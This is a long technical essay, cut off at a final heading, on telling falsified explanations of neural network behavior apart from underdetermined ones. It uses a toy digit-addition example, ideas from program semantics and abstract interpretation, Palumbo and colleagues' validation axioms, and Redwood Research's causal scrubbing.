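# Underdetermined versus falsified explanations of neural network behavior

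## What it means for an explanation to be wrong or to be silent

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes the internal steps by which the network turns inputs into outputs. Researchers test the explanation by comparing the behavior it predicts with what the network does. If the network does not behave as predicted, the explanation is falsified. If the explanation doesn't determine what the network will do on some inputs, it is underdetermined on those inputs. Both failures matter to anyone who wants to use an explanation as evidence that an AI system is safe, because the system will receive both kinds of input, and a wrong prediction requires a different remedy from a missing one.

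### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. An input such as a sentence or an image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives from earlier layers and passes on the results, and the last layer produces the output. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from input to input. Training automatically changes the weights little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples, and after that the weights stay fixed.

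*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only a neural network's training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms the network learns. In one of its examples, a small network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. People would have carried digits instead, and researchers worked out the network's strategy only afterwards.

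Sharkey and colleagues say that someone who understands a network can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. They describe reverse engineering a network in three steps: take it apart, describe what each part does, and test the description by experiment.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something a person can name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, counts a pattern as a feature only if it predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behavior connected with that concept. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that together carry out a particular behavior.

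The best-known circuit completes repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. It consists of two attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. One head copies information about each item to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, the other head finds that position and predicts the item there. An explanation consisting only of this circuit gives a definite prediction wherever a text repeats itself, but no prediction for text without repetition.

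Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list four requirements for an explanation. It must concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace a continuous causal chain from input to output, and yield testable predictions. Few explanations of large networks trace that chain without gaps. A researcher may find a component that retrieves facts about Paris (an example from Barez and colleagues) and still not know which other components contribute to the same answers.

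### Ablation and interchange interventions

To test whether a part matters, researchers ablate it. They replace its activity with zeros, an average, or activity from another input, and see whether the network's behavior changes. A circuit is necessary for a behavior if ablating it damages the behavior, and sufficient if the behavior survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. It typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behavior, and components outside it may handle the edge cases.

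Ablation supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If changing the activity at some layer changes how often the chatbot refuses, the experimenter may conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism or that the result extends to new jailbreaks. The effect also doesn't show what the component does, since the same effect can fit different accounts of its role, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes. After an ablation, later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies across inputs, so the measured change also reflects their response.

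An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim, that a certain place in the network holds a certain intermediate result. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two digits, stores the partial sum at one location, and then adds the third. The network outputs 6 on the input 1, 2, 3. The experimenter then runs it on 4, 5, 6, copies the activity at that location, and writes it into the run on 1, 2, 3. If the location holds the partial sum, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and any other output counts against the hypothesis.

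*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of the method, would call 1, 2, 3 the base input and 4, 5, 6 the source. An experimenter repeats the swap over many such pairs and makes the same swap in the explanation each time. *PLOT* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of pairs on which the network and the explanation then agree.

### Permitted behaviors, coverage and error

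All of these tests compare what an explanation permits with what a network does, and a little notation makes the comparison exact. Let f(x) be the network's behavior on input x. An explanation E assigns to each input x a set E(x), which contains the behaviors that E permits on x. Then:

- E is falsified on x if f(x) lies outside E(x).
- E is underdetermined on x if E(x) has more than one member.
- E is silent on x if E(x) contains every possible behavior.

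An explanation can be both underdetermined and falsified on the same input, as when it permits 1 or 11 for 5 + 6 and the network outputs 7. An explanation that is silent on an input permits every output, so no output can falsify it there. Requiring testable predictions therefore rules out an explanation that is silent on every input, but not one that is silent on most. Computer scientists have long used partial descriptions of programs. Hoare triples specify a result only under a stated condition, and a relation called refinement holds between a description and the programs whose behavior it permits.

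Coverage and error rate summarize an explanation's record. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the explanation predicts exactly one behavior. Error rate is the share of covered inputs for which that prediction is false.

A small invented case shows how the numbers work. A network receives two digits from 0 to 9, which makes 100 possible inputs, and outputs a whole number from 0 to 18. It adds correctly with one exception. Whenever the sum is ten, it outputs 0. Nine inputs trigger the exception, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1. Now take three explanations of this network:

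- A: it outputs the sum.
- B: it outputs the sum when that is below ten.
- C: it outputs the sum when that is below ten, and otherwise either the sum or the sum minus ten.

Suppose also that a safety argument depends on the claim that the network outputs 0 only for 0 + 0. The claim is false because ten inputs produce 0. An explanation settles whether the output is 0 for a given input if the outputs it permits for that input are all 0 or all nonzero.

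| | Permitted when the sum is below ten (55 inputs) | Permitted when the sum is ten or more (45 inputs) | Coverage | Errors on covered inputs | Inputs on which it settles whether the output is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the sum | the sum | 100% | 9 of 100 | 100, nine of them wrongly |
| B | the sum | any output | 55% | 0 of 55 | 55 |
| C | the sum | the sum, or the sum minus ten | 55% | 0 of 55 | 91 |

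Anyone who relies on A will accept the claim and be wrong. A gives no indication of which nine inputs it gets wrong, so only testing can find them, and twenty inputs drawn at random (with repeats allowed) would miss all nine about 15 percent of the time. B gives the right answer on 55 inputs and leaves 45 to examine. C does better than B without predicting any more outputs, because it limits what the network can return on those 45. For example, it permits 11 or 1 when the sum is 11, and 18 or 8 when the sum is 18. Among these inputs, C permits 0 only when the sum is 10, where the output may be 10 or 0. Only nine inputs have that sum, and running the network on them exposes the exception.

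B and C have the same coverage and the same error rate, but C is more useful because it rules out more on the inputs it does not cover. On each of the 45 larger sums, B permits all 19 possible outputs and C permits two. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, calls this property precision, the degree to which an explanation's predictions concentrate in a small part of what could happen, and treats it as a virtue in its own right. Extra precision helps only with some questions, however. If the safety argument depended on whether the output has two digits, C would settle the same 55 inputs as B, because on every larger sum it permits one two-digit output and one single-digit output.

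The figures also depend on which inputs one counts. The addition network has 100 inputs, which all count equally, but nobody can list every text that a language model might receive. Researchers who look for the circuit behind a capability usually define the capability by a set of example prompts, as Barez and colleagues describe. That set is the explanation's scope, meaning the only inputs it is about. Coverage can be complete within the scope and close to zero over everything users might type. Weighting inputs by frequency distorts the figures in a different way, because a failure on rare inputs hardly changes the average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning that lists coverage and faithfulness as separate requirements, warns that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter on rare inputs.

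Barez and colleagues use the word "coverage" differently. Their "behavioural coverage" is the share of prompts on which intervening on a set of components has a noticeable effect. An intervention can have such an effect on a prompt where nobody can predict what the network will do, so a high score on their measure is compatible with low coverage in the sense used here.

### Inputs, steps and rivals

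B is incomplete because it is silent about some inputs. An explanation can also predict every output but be incomplete because it leaves out the steps in between. The statement "the network outputs the sum, except that it outputs 0 when the sum is ten" is correct for all 100 inputs, but it doesn't describe how the network computes its answers. At least two procedures would produce the same 100 outputs. The network might compute the whole sum and then replace a ten with a zero, or it might compute the last digit and the carry separately and drop the carry whenever the last digit is 0.

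An interchange intervention can distinguish the two procedures. Suppose we run the network on 4 + 7 but replace the activity at the location under study with the activity that 2 + 3 produces there. If the location holds the whole sum, the output becomes 5. If it holds only the last digit, the carry from 4 + 7 survives and the output becomes 15. The definitions above apply unchanged if we treat each swap as a further input and the altered network's output as the behavior. The statement that describes only outputs is silent on every swap, while each procedure makes predictions that an experiment could falsify.

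Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their steps also match. Behavioral faithfulness does not guarantee explanatory faithfulness. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that gives the correct output on all four of its possible inputs, each a pair of true-or-false values. When the experimenters swapped the activity meant to correspond to the explanation's two intermediate variables, the network and the explanation disagreed on 6 of the 32 swaps, for an accuracy of 81.25 percent. The explanation was therefore wrong about the network's steps, even though it matched the output for every input.

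Leaving intermediate steps out of an explanation can raise such a score. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) measured this effect in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then tested several hypotheses about what each layer holds. One hypothesis, which they call the trivial model, was that the network produces the total in a single step, with no partial sums. It passed every swap at every layer because it specifies nothing between input and output. The hypotheses that did specify intermediate steps were only partly accurate in the middle layers.

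To fix this, they assigned different inputs to different hypotheses and left the remainder to the trivial model. They call the share of inputs not left to the trivial model the strength of the combined explanation. Strength is the equivalent of coverage for internal steps. In a second experiment, on a logic task with 64 inputs, single hypotheses could account for at most half of the inputs when the researchers required perfect accuracy. One combination accounted for 75 percent and another for 88 percent. When the researchers lowered the required accuracy to 80 percent, every hypothesis, single or combined, accounted for all the inputs. An accuracy score therefore means little unless one also knows how many inputs the explanation left to the trivial model.

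A third kind of incompleteness is in the evidence. Several explanations may each be definite about inputs and steps, contradict one another, and fit everything anyone has observed. Philosophers of science usually call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence doesn't determine which theory is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. An observer who knows only this can rule out six oranges, but can't tell whether the person bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. The usage defined above is different, since it refers to an explanation that doesn't determine the behavior. Hu and colleagues follow the philosophers when they call learned features underdetermined as mechanisms, because the same activations can be broken down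 into features in more than one way.

Rival explanations of this kind occur in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin *Evaluating Explanations* with two teams that analyzed the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that cannot both be right. Choosing the smallest and most faithful candidate does not always help, because many incompatible circuits can meet both criteria, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes.

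The two senses of the word coincide when someone has to act on a set of rival explanations without knowing which is true. The rivals then act as a single explanation that permits, on each input, every behavior that at least one of them permits. For example, suppose that researchers have tested the addition network only on the 55 inputs whose sum is below ten. Explanation A, that the network outputs the sum, fits all the tests, and so does a rival, D, that it outputs the last digit of the sum. On the other 45 inputs, A permits the sum and D permits the sum minus ten. Combining A and D in this way gives explanation C.

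Joshi and colleagues use the language of causal inference to describe how evidence picks out a class of explanations that fit it equally well. The evidence settles a quantity only if that quantity is the same throughout the class. The rival explanations A and D agree on the output for 55 inputs, and on whether the output is 0 for 91 inputs.

The network behaves as A predicts on some of the larger sums and as D predicts on others. Its outputs falsify A on 9 inputs and D on 36, but they do not falsify the union of A and D on any. Someone who assumed that one of the rivals must be true would stop after a single test. The network outputs 12 for 5 + 7, which eliminates D, so they would accept A for all 100 inputs, including the nine it gets wrong. Keeping the union avoids this mistake but requires checking more inputs.

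The protection depends on which rivals are listed. A third explanation, that the network outputs the sum when it is below ten and 0 otherwise, also fits the 55 tests. Adding it to the list makes 0 a permitted output for every sum from 11 to 18, which reopens the question A and D had settled for those 36 inputs. The network never outputs 0 on those inputs, but the 55 tests cannot show that. C's advantage over B on the safety question was real only because C happened to be true, and showing that C is true requires evidence from the larger sums.

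## What the theory of programs says about partial descriptions

Computer scientists often describe programs incompletely on purpose, specifying only what matters so that the programmer is free to choose the rest. Over half a century they have worked out what it means for one partial description to contain more information than another, and for a program to satisfy a description that leaves cases open. Both ideas apply directly to explanations A, B and C of the digit-addition network.

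### The undefined value and the information order

A mathematical function normally gives a value for every input, but a program may run forever and give none. Scott and Strachey (1971) encountered this problem in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages* when trying to define what a program means independently of any machine. They considered a command that performs a test, exits if the test fails, and otherwise does some work and starts again. This description suggests an equation, and they wanted the command's meaning to be a function that satisfies it. For some tests and some work, the computation never ends, so no ordinary function satisfies the equation.

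The usual remedy is to allow partial functions, which have no value on some inputs. Scott and Strachey also added a special value, ⊥ (read "bottom"), that stands for "undefined". Scott had already added such elements to the integers and the truth values in *A type-theoretical alternative to ISWIM, CUCH, OWHY* (1993), which he first circulated in 1969.

The new value, ⊥, comes with an ordering. Scott and Strachey write x ⊑ y when x is a poorer version of y, meaning that someone could improve x into y without changing anything definite in x. The ordering doesn't measure numerical closeness. Neither 9 nor 2 approximates 10, but ⊥ approximates all three. One function approximates another, f ⊑ g, if f(x) ⊑ g(x) for every input x, so g must agree with f wherever f has an ordinary value and can take any value where f is undefined.

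Explanation B gives the sum when the sum is below ten and ⊥ otherwise. Let N be the table of the network's actual outputs. Then B ⊑ N, since the two agree on all 55 inputs where B has a value. Explanation A does not approximate N, because it gives 10 for 4 + 6 and the network outputs 0.

Adding to B the true claim that the network outputs 0 when the sum is ten gives an explanation that covers 64 inputs and lies above B in the order but still below N. Each further true claim moves the explanation higher, until it coincides with N. False claims also move B upward. A keeps all of B's values and adds 45 more, nine of them wrong, so B ⊑ A. The order measures how much a description specifies, and only a comparison with N can show whether what it specifies is true.

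⊥ alone cannot express explanation C, because "10 or 0" and "anything at all" would both become ⊥. The sets of permitted behaviors E(x) distinguish the two. E ⊑ E′ means that E′(x) is contained in E(x) for every x. A silent explanation, which permits everything, then takes the place of ⊥. An explanation that permits nothing is at the other extreme and corresponds to a value that Scott and Strachey call "top" and read as "overdefined". In this order, B lies below C. Both A and N lie above C, and neither lies above the other.

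### Preconditions and termination

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P {Q} R for claims about programs. It means that if the condition P holds before program Q starts, then R holds when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and "true" in its place means that there is none. The three explanations become:

- A: true {network} output = a + b
- B: a + b < 10 {network} output = a + b
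- C: B's triple, together with a + b ≥ 10 {network} output = a + b or a + b − 10

Hoare gives two rules for deriving new triples from old ones. One replaces R with anything that follows from it, and the other replaces P with any condition that implies it. For example, B implies that the network outputs a single digit whenever the sum is below five. Both rules discard information, and neither can turn a true triple into a false one. Getting from B to A would require dropping the precondition, which no rule allows. Yet researchers drop it whenever they test an explanation on one set of inputs and then assume that it holds on all of them.

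A triple also does not guarantee that the program will finish. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0, and as long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. He proves, with no precondition, that if the program finishes, r is smaller than y and x = r + y × q. If y is 0, the subtraction never changes r and the program runs forever. Hoare's integers are nonnegative, so r cannot be smaller than 0, but the triple is still true because it only covers runs that finish. Computer scientists call this partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that the program finish.

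A single pass through a neural network always finishes because it consists of a fixed number of calculations, but an AI agent that acts until it produces a stop signal may never finish. The claim that every task the agent completes ends safely would be true even if the agent never completed a task.

### Refinement

A program refines a specification if it does only what the specification permits. Back's *On the notion of correct refinement of programs* bases its definition on the principle that each refinement step should preserve correctness, so what counts as a refinement depends on whether one requires partial or total correctness. Larsen's *Modal Specifications* treats a specification as the set of programs that implement it correctly. Each refinement shrinks the set, and the finished program belongs to the last one. Insertion sort and bubble sort both implement a specification that requires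 only a sorted list, and a programmer narrows it down by choosing one.

A partly written program can still have an exact meaning. Morgan (1988) extended an existing programming language with statements that specify what the unwritten parts of a program must do. A partial explanation of a network has a similar form, describing some components in detail and only loosely limiting what the others do.

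The network refines an explanation E if f(x) is in E(x) for every input x, that is, if no input falsifies E. It therefore refines B and C but not A. For the 100 inputs, A permits exactly one table of outputs, C permits 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion), and B permits 19⁴⁵ (roughly 3.5 × 10⁵⁷).

Refinement does not distinguish a near miss from a complete mismatch. A's single table matches the network on 91 inputs, while a table picked at random from those B permits would match it on only about 57. A is the best of the three for guessing the output for a random pair of digits, but the worst for establishing that the network never does something, because nothing follows about the network from a specification it does not refine. Refinement also cannot separate true explanations that rule out a great deal from those that rule out almost nothing, since every network refines an explanation that permits everything.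 The information order provides that distinction.

### Underspecification, nondeterminism and undefined behavior

Explanation C permits 2 or 12 for 5 + 7. This could mean that the network always gives the same answer, but C doesn't specify which one. Computer scientists call this underspecification. It could also mean that the network is nondeterministic and returns 2 on some runs and 12 on others. If C is merely underspecified, a single run on 5 + 7 shows which answer the network always gives. If the network is nondeterministic, a run that returns 12 shows only that 12 is possible.

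Antonik, Huth and colleagues (2008), in *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications*, give an example of the underspecified kind. A short program sets y to 0 and then replaces it with f(y), where f is an unspecified function. Depending on the choice of f, the resulting program makes y odd or even. Both versions refine the original description, but neither refines the other.

Hoare's nine laws for nonnegative integers, such as x + y = y + x, also describe computer arithmetic only partially. A computer can store only finitely many integers, so its designers must decide what happens when a result is too large. On a machine that stores only 0, 1, 2 and 3, computing 2 + 3 might stop the program, return the maximum of 3, or wrap around to 1. The nine laws hold under all three designs, so they don't determine 2 + 3, even though each machine handles it in one definite way. A proof that uses only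 the nine laws is valid on every such machine, but one that relies on wrapping around must state that rule as a precondition. Anyone who moves the program to another machine can then see which steps might no longer hold.

Language models involve both underspecification and nondeterminism. With fixed weights, the network computes a definite probability for each possible next word, and an explanation that omits some of these probabilities is underspecified. The surrounding software usually picks a word at random, which makes the text nondeterministic. One harmless answer to a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model never gives a harmful one.

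The standard for the programming language C distinguishes unspecified behavior, where the compiler may choose among two or more possibilities, from undefined behavior, where the standard imposes no requirement and anything may happen. For example, the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments is unspecified, while the result of adding 1 to the largest number a signed integer can hold is undefined. Explanation C resembles the unspecified case because it permits two outputs for each larger sum, and explanation B resembles the undefined one.

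On most processors, that addition wraps around to a large negative number, so a programmer might try to detect the overflow by checking whether x + 1 is less than x. An optimizing compiler may delete this check, because it is always false without an overflow, and with an overflow the standard allows any outcome, including one in which the program reports nothing. The same source code can then catch the error in a test build and miss it in the optimized build that users receive. Anyone who filled the gap with the obvious guess, that the number wraps around and the check works, would be wrong about the optimized build.

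### What must happen and what may happen

The sets E(x) describe what a network may do. They can't express that a system must be able to do something while leaving everything else open. *A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988) introduced specifications that can express both. A modal specification describes a system as a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another. It marks which actions are allowed and which of those are required. One specification refines another if it allows nothing the other forbids and requires everything the other requires. The weakest specification allows every action and requires none, so every system implements it.

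Larsen complained that earlier notations fixed all of a system's behavior at the start. Antonik and colleagues illustrate the problem with two descriptions of a simple measuring device. In the first, the device receives a request, reads its sensor and reports the value. In the second, it reads its sensor and writes the value to a log. If each description is complete, they contradict each other, because the first has no logging and the second has no requests. Modal versions resolve the conflict. The first requires requests and reports and allows logging, while the second requires logging and allows requests and reports, so a single device can satisfy both.

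The same problem arises when someone treats a finding about one circuit as a complete explanation of a network's behavior. An ablation that shows that a component is necessary supports only a "must" claim. The claim that a circuit is sufficient, so that nothing outside it matters, is a "may" claim and needs a separate test. Two circuits for the same behavior can both be genuine if the evidence for each supports only a "must" claim.

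Modal specifications can also rule out a fault. Antonik and colleagues suggest writing one specification for the system and another for the fault, then checking whether any single implementation satisfies both. If none does, no system that implements the first specification can have the fault. If one does, it shows where the first specification is too loose. Suppose the fault is that the addition network outputs 0 for some input other than 0 + 0. No table of outputs satisfies both A and this fault, so A would rule the fault out if the network refined A. Many tables satisfy both C and the fault, and all of them output 0 for at least one pair of digits that sum to ten.

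### False alarms and missed errors

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a general theory of how to draw valid conclusions about a program by analyzing a simplified version of it. A simple form tracks ranges instead of exact values. If a and b each lie between 0 and 9, then a + b lies between 0 and 18, and the analyst knows this without trying any inputs. But the same method puts a − a, which is always 0, between −9 and 9, because the ranges do not record that the two numbers are equal. An analysis that looks for negative results would therefore raise a false alarm over a − a.

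Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, calls an abstraction sound if every conclusion drawn from it is true of the program, and complete if it omits nothing relevant to the question. An incomplete abstraction produces false alarms, while an unsound one can pass a faulty program as correct. Cousot notes that debugging is unsound because it leaves out some of the program's possible runs. For any interesting property, no tool can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every program, so designers who want guarantees give up completeness and accept false alarms. For particular kinds of programs and properties, engineers have built sound tools that raise few or no false alarms, and industry uses them.

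The three explanations of the addition network fall into these categories. Suppose an analyst wants to find every input other than 0 + 0 for which the network outputs 0, and flags each input for which the explanation allows that output.

| Explanation | Inputs flagged | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 45 | 36 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0 |

B and C are sound over-approximations, since on every input they permit what the network does and possibly more. A is unsound.

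### Axioms for mechanistic explanations

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, apply abstract interpretation to neural networks. They treat the network as a program with a series of steps, usually its layers or blocks, and the explanation as a second, readable program with the same number of steps. An abstraction function α translates the network's activity after a given step into something a person can name, such as "the partial sum is 3". A concretization function γ translates that description into network activity that represents it.

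Let t(x) be the network's output on input x, and Tᵢ(x) its activity after step i. Let hᵢ be the explanation's version of step i, and Hᵢ(x) the state the explanation reaches after i steps of its own. Let restᵢ be the network's remaining steps. The axioms require each of these equations to hold, at every step i, with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn from a chosen distribution D:

1. Prefix equivalence: α(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x). The explanation, run from the start, reaches the state that one reads off the network.
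2. Component equivalence: α(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(α(Tᵢ₋₁(x))). The explanation's version of a single step gives the right result when it starts from the network's own previous state.
3. Prefix replaceability: t(x) = restᵢ(γ(Hᵢ(x))). Replacing the network's first i steps with the explanation's leaves the output unchanged.
4. Component replaceability: t(x) = restᵢ(γ(hᵢ(α(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))). Replacing only step i leaves the output unchanged.

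Two more axioms concern whether the explanation can be compiled back into a network. The strong version requires a network identical to the original, including its weights, while the weak version requires only the same architecture. Palumbo and colleagues state these two axioms informally and leave them for future work. They check the other four by counting violations on test inputs and report the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval as ε, so ε is above zero even when they find no violations.

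Their main case study is a small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula like "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)", but with ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables. The task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false makes the whole formula true, and the network was right on 99.76 percent of test formulas. According to the explanation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer check it against various of the 32 possible assignments, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons responds strongly enough.

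Palumbo and colleagues also deliberately damaged the explanation by giving each clause in its parsing step a 1 percent chance of being replaced with a random clause. Each cell below gives ε for the original explanation, then for the damaged one.

| | Parse clauses | Check assignments | Combine results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% → 9.55% | 18.2% → 21.2% | 1.28% → 3.15% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% → 9.42% | 18.2% → 18.2% | 0.43% → 0.43% |
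| Prefix replaceability | 4.18% → 5.83% | 1.28% → 3.12% | 1.28% → 3.18% |
| Component replaceability | 4.18% → 5.81% | 1.28% → 1.28% | 0.43% → 0.43% |

The component tests of the later steps miss the damage because each starts from the network's own correct state. The prefix tests detect it because they carry the explanation's mistakes forward. Adding up the errors of the individual steps gives an upper bound on the total error, but here that bound is nearly 19 percent, while the actual disagreement on the final answer is 1.28 percent. With many steps, the bound soon exceeds 100 percent. This is why Palumbo and colleagues insist on testing the prefixes directly.

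The figures for the middle step come from an explanation that describes each neuron with a small decision tree. A simpler alternative describes each neuron by a list of assignments, any of which activates it. The simpler explanation was worse at predicting which neurons respond, with an ε of 30.9 percent against 18.2, but better at predicting the final answer, with an ε of 0.29 percent against 1.28. Anyone who compared only outputs would have picked the simpler explanation, even though it is less accurate about the network's steps.

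The results also depend heavily on the translations between network and explanation. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active above 0.5, but set it to 2 when they write it back into the network. Without this amplification, the replacement changed the network's answer on about 25 percent of formulas for the decision trees and 13.5 percent for the simpler lists. The parsing step matches almost perfectly only if "x₀ or x₁" counts as the same clause as "x₁ or x₀". If the order must also match, ε rises to 85 percent.

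The effect is even stronger in their second case study, a network that adds numbers modulo 113. They tested the explanation that Nanda and colleagues published in 2023, in which the network uses trigonometric identities to combine its wave representations of the numbers. The original evidence resembled checks of the component axioms and did not cover the prefixes. The explanation passed every test when Palumbo and colleagues treated intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. But it failed on every input when they instead rounded the values in the middle step to one decimal place. Whether the evidence falsifies this explanation therefore depends on how precisely one interprets its claims about the intermediate values.

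A translation can hide an error in the explanation. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a network that passes on 1/x at a point where the explanation has x. Interchange interventions cannot detect the difference, because every swap gives matching results. The axioms can detect it if α and γ have to be simple, such as linear maps, but not if they can be any function, because α can then invert the number. The axioms can also miss an error when two parts of a network do the same job, since replacing one of them with a faulty description changes nothing as long as the other still works. An axiom that replaces several parts at once would detect this error, but Palumbo and colleagues have no efficient way to check it.

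For safety arguments, the most important change from classical abstract interpretation is the ε. A sound abstraction misses no errors. An explanation with an ε of 1 percent may be wrong on 1 percent of inputs from D, and all of the harmful behavior could lie there. The readable program also has to produce an answer for every input. The closest alternative to leaving an input unanswered is to exclude it from D, which works much like Hoare's precondition. If D includes only sums below ten, even explanation A makes no errors.

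### Specifications for programs that nobody specified

Cousot defines a specification as a description of what a program's executions are "supposed to do". If the program does something else, the programmer fixes the program. Researchers infer an explanation of a neural network from the finished network, so when the two disagree, the explanation needs correcting. The word "refines" obscures this difference. A programmer who starts from a specification can check at each step that the program does only what it allows, whereas researchers must find out whether an existing network does only what their explanation allows, usually from a sample of inputs.

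Gaps in specifications and gaps in explanations also have different origins. Larsen wanted loose specifications so that designers could postpone decisions. In a trained network, the weights already determine what happens on every input, so a gap in the explanation reflects only what researchers have not found out. This also weakens the comparison with undefined behavior in C, where compiler writers read the standard and use the freedom it gives them. Researchers write an explanation of a network after training, so the explanation had no effect on how the network was trained, and a gap in it is not by itself a reason to expect either strange or ordinary behavior there.

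Hoare wrote that all the properties of a program follow, in principle, from its text. A network's properties likewise follow from its weights, and researchers have proved some properties of small trained networks from the weights alone. For larger networks, they mostly must rely on tests, which are unsound in Cousot's sense.

Preconditions are also somewhat weaker for explanations of language models than for programs. When a programmer writes a + b < 10 as the precondition of a routine, whoever calls the routine is responsible for checking that condition, and the program can check it again before proceeding. The users of a language model have never seen an explanation's precondition and have no obligation to meet it. Often nobody could check it anyway, because researchers state it as a list of example prompts, with no rule for deciding whether a new prompt belongs.

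## The view that a gap must be counted at its worst

An explanation that leaves some behavior unspecified fits many different networks, and the network under study could be any of them. On the strictest view, a safety argument may include only claims that hold for all of them, including the most harmful. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a study of one method for testing explanations, states that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

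In the addition example, assuming the worst about the gap flagged 45 inputs under explanation B and nine under explanation C. In both cases, the flagged inputs included all nine real errors.

The main argument for this view is that an explanation gives no reason to prefer one compatible network over another. Someone who expects the real network to be one of the harmless ones must be relying on another assumption, such as how trained networks usually turn out. If they can state and defend that assumption, it becomes part of the explanation and rules out some of the bad cases. Until then, they have no grounds for assuming anything better than the worst case. Averages over typical inputs don't help much, because people who want to misuse a system will search for the inputs on which it fails.

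Assuming the worst about a gap is a safeguard only if the explanation is true. Explanation A is false on nine inputs, and even the worst case looks harmless under it. Researchers must therefore first establish that an explanation is true, which they initially tried to do with tests.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, introduced the most systematic of these tests. Redwood's researchers were dissatisfied with the improvised checks that others used to support their explanations. Their method simultaneously makes every replacement that a hypothesis implies should be harmless, then measures whether the network still performs as well.

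A hypothesis consists of a diagram of the network's calculation, a simpler diagram that a person can read, and a matching between the two. In one example, the network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component P computes whether the first number is greater than 3, Q does the same for the second number, and S computes whether either number is greater than 3. Another component, R, also feeds into S but is assumed to be irrelevant.

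If this is right, P's activity on the input 5, 6, 7 should be interchangeable with its activity on 8, 0, 4, because the first number is greater than 3 in both. R's activity could come from any input at all. The algorithm applies this reasoning to the whole network:

1. Pick a reference input at random and start from the network's output.
2. For each important component that feeds into the current one, draw a new input at random from those on which the hypothesis gives that component the same value as on the reference input.
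3. Use the new input as the reference for that component, and repeat step 2 for whatever feeds into it, until reaching the network's input.
4. For unimportant components, use their activity on a randomly drawn input.
5. Calculate the output from this patchwork and score it against the correct answer for the original reference input.
6. Repeat many times and compare the average loss, a measure of error, with the network's normal loss.

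The score is 100 percent if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0 percent if the scrubbed network does no better than it would with the correct answers shuffled. Redwood Research borrowed activity from other inputs because setting a component to zero or to its average can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. Borrowed activity stays within its usual range but carries no information about the current input.

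They first tried the method on a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to their hypothesis, two attention heads check that the string has equally many opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, and a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis scored 88 percent when they added an account of how the first two heads work, 84 percent when they added an account of the third head instead, and 72 percent when they added both. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

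They also tested the circuit that completes repeated text in a two-layer language model, using web text where repetition often helps predict what comes next. The simple version of the explanation scored only 35 percent. The score rose to 86 percent after they revised the explanation to let the circuit compare three consecutive pieces of text instead of one and to let information travel along more paths.

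Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote that these results led the team to give up interpretability research. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy. A colleague replied that scrubbing had worked reasonably well on toy networks, where the published explanation of modular addition held up.

### False and empty hypotheses that pass

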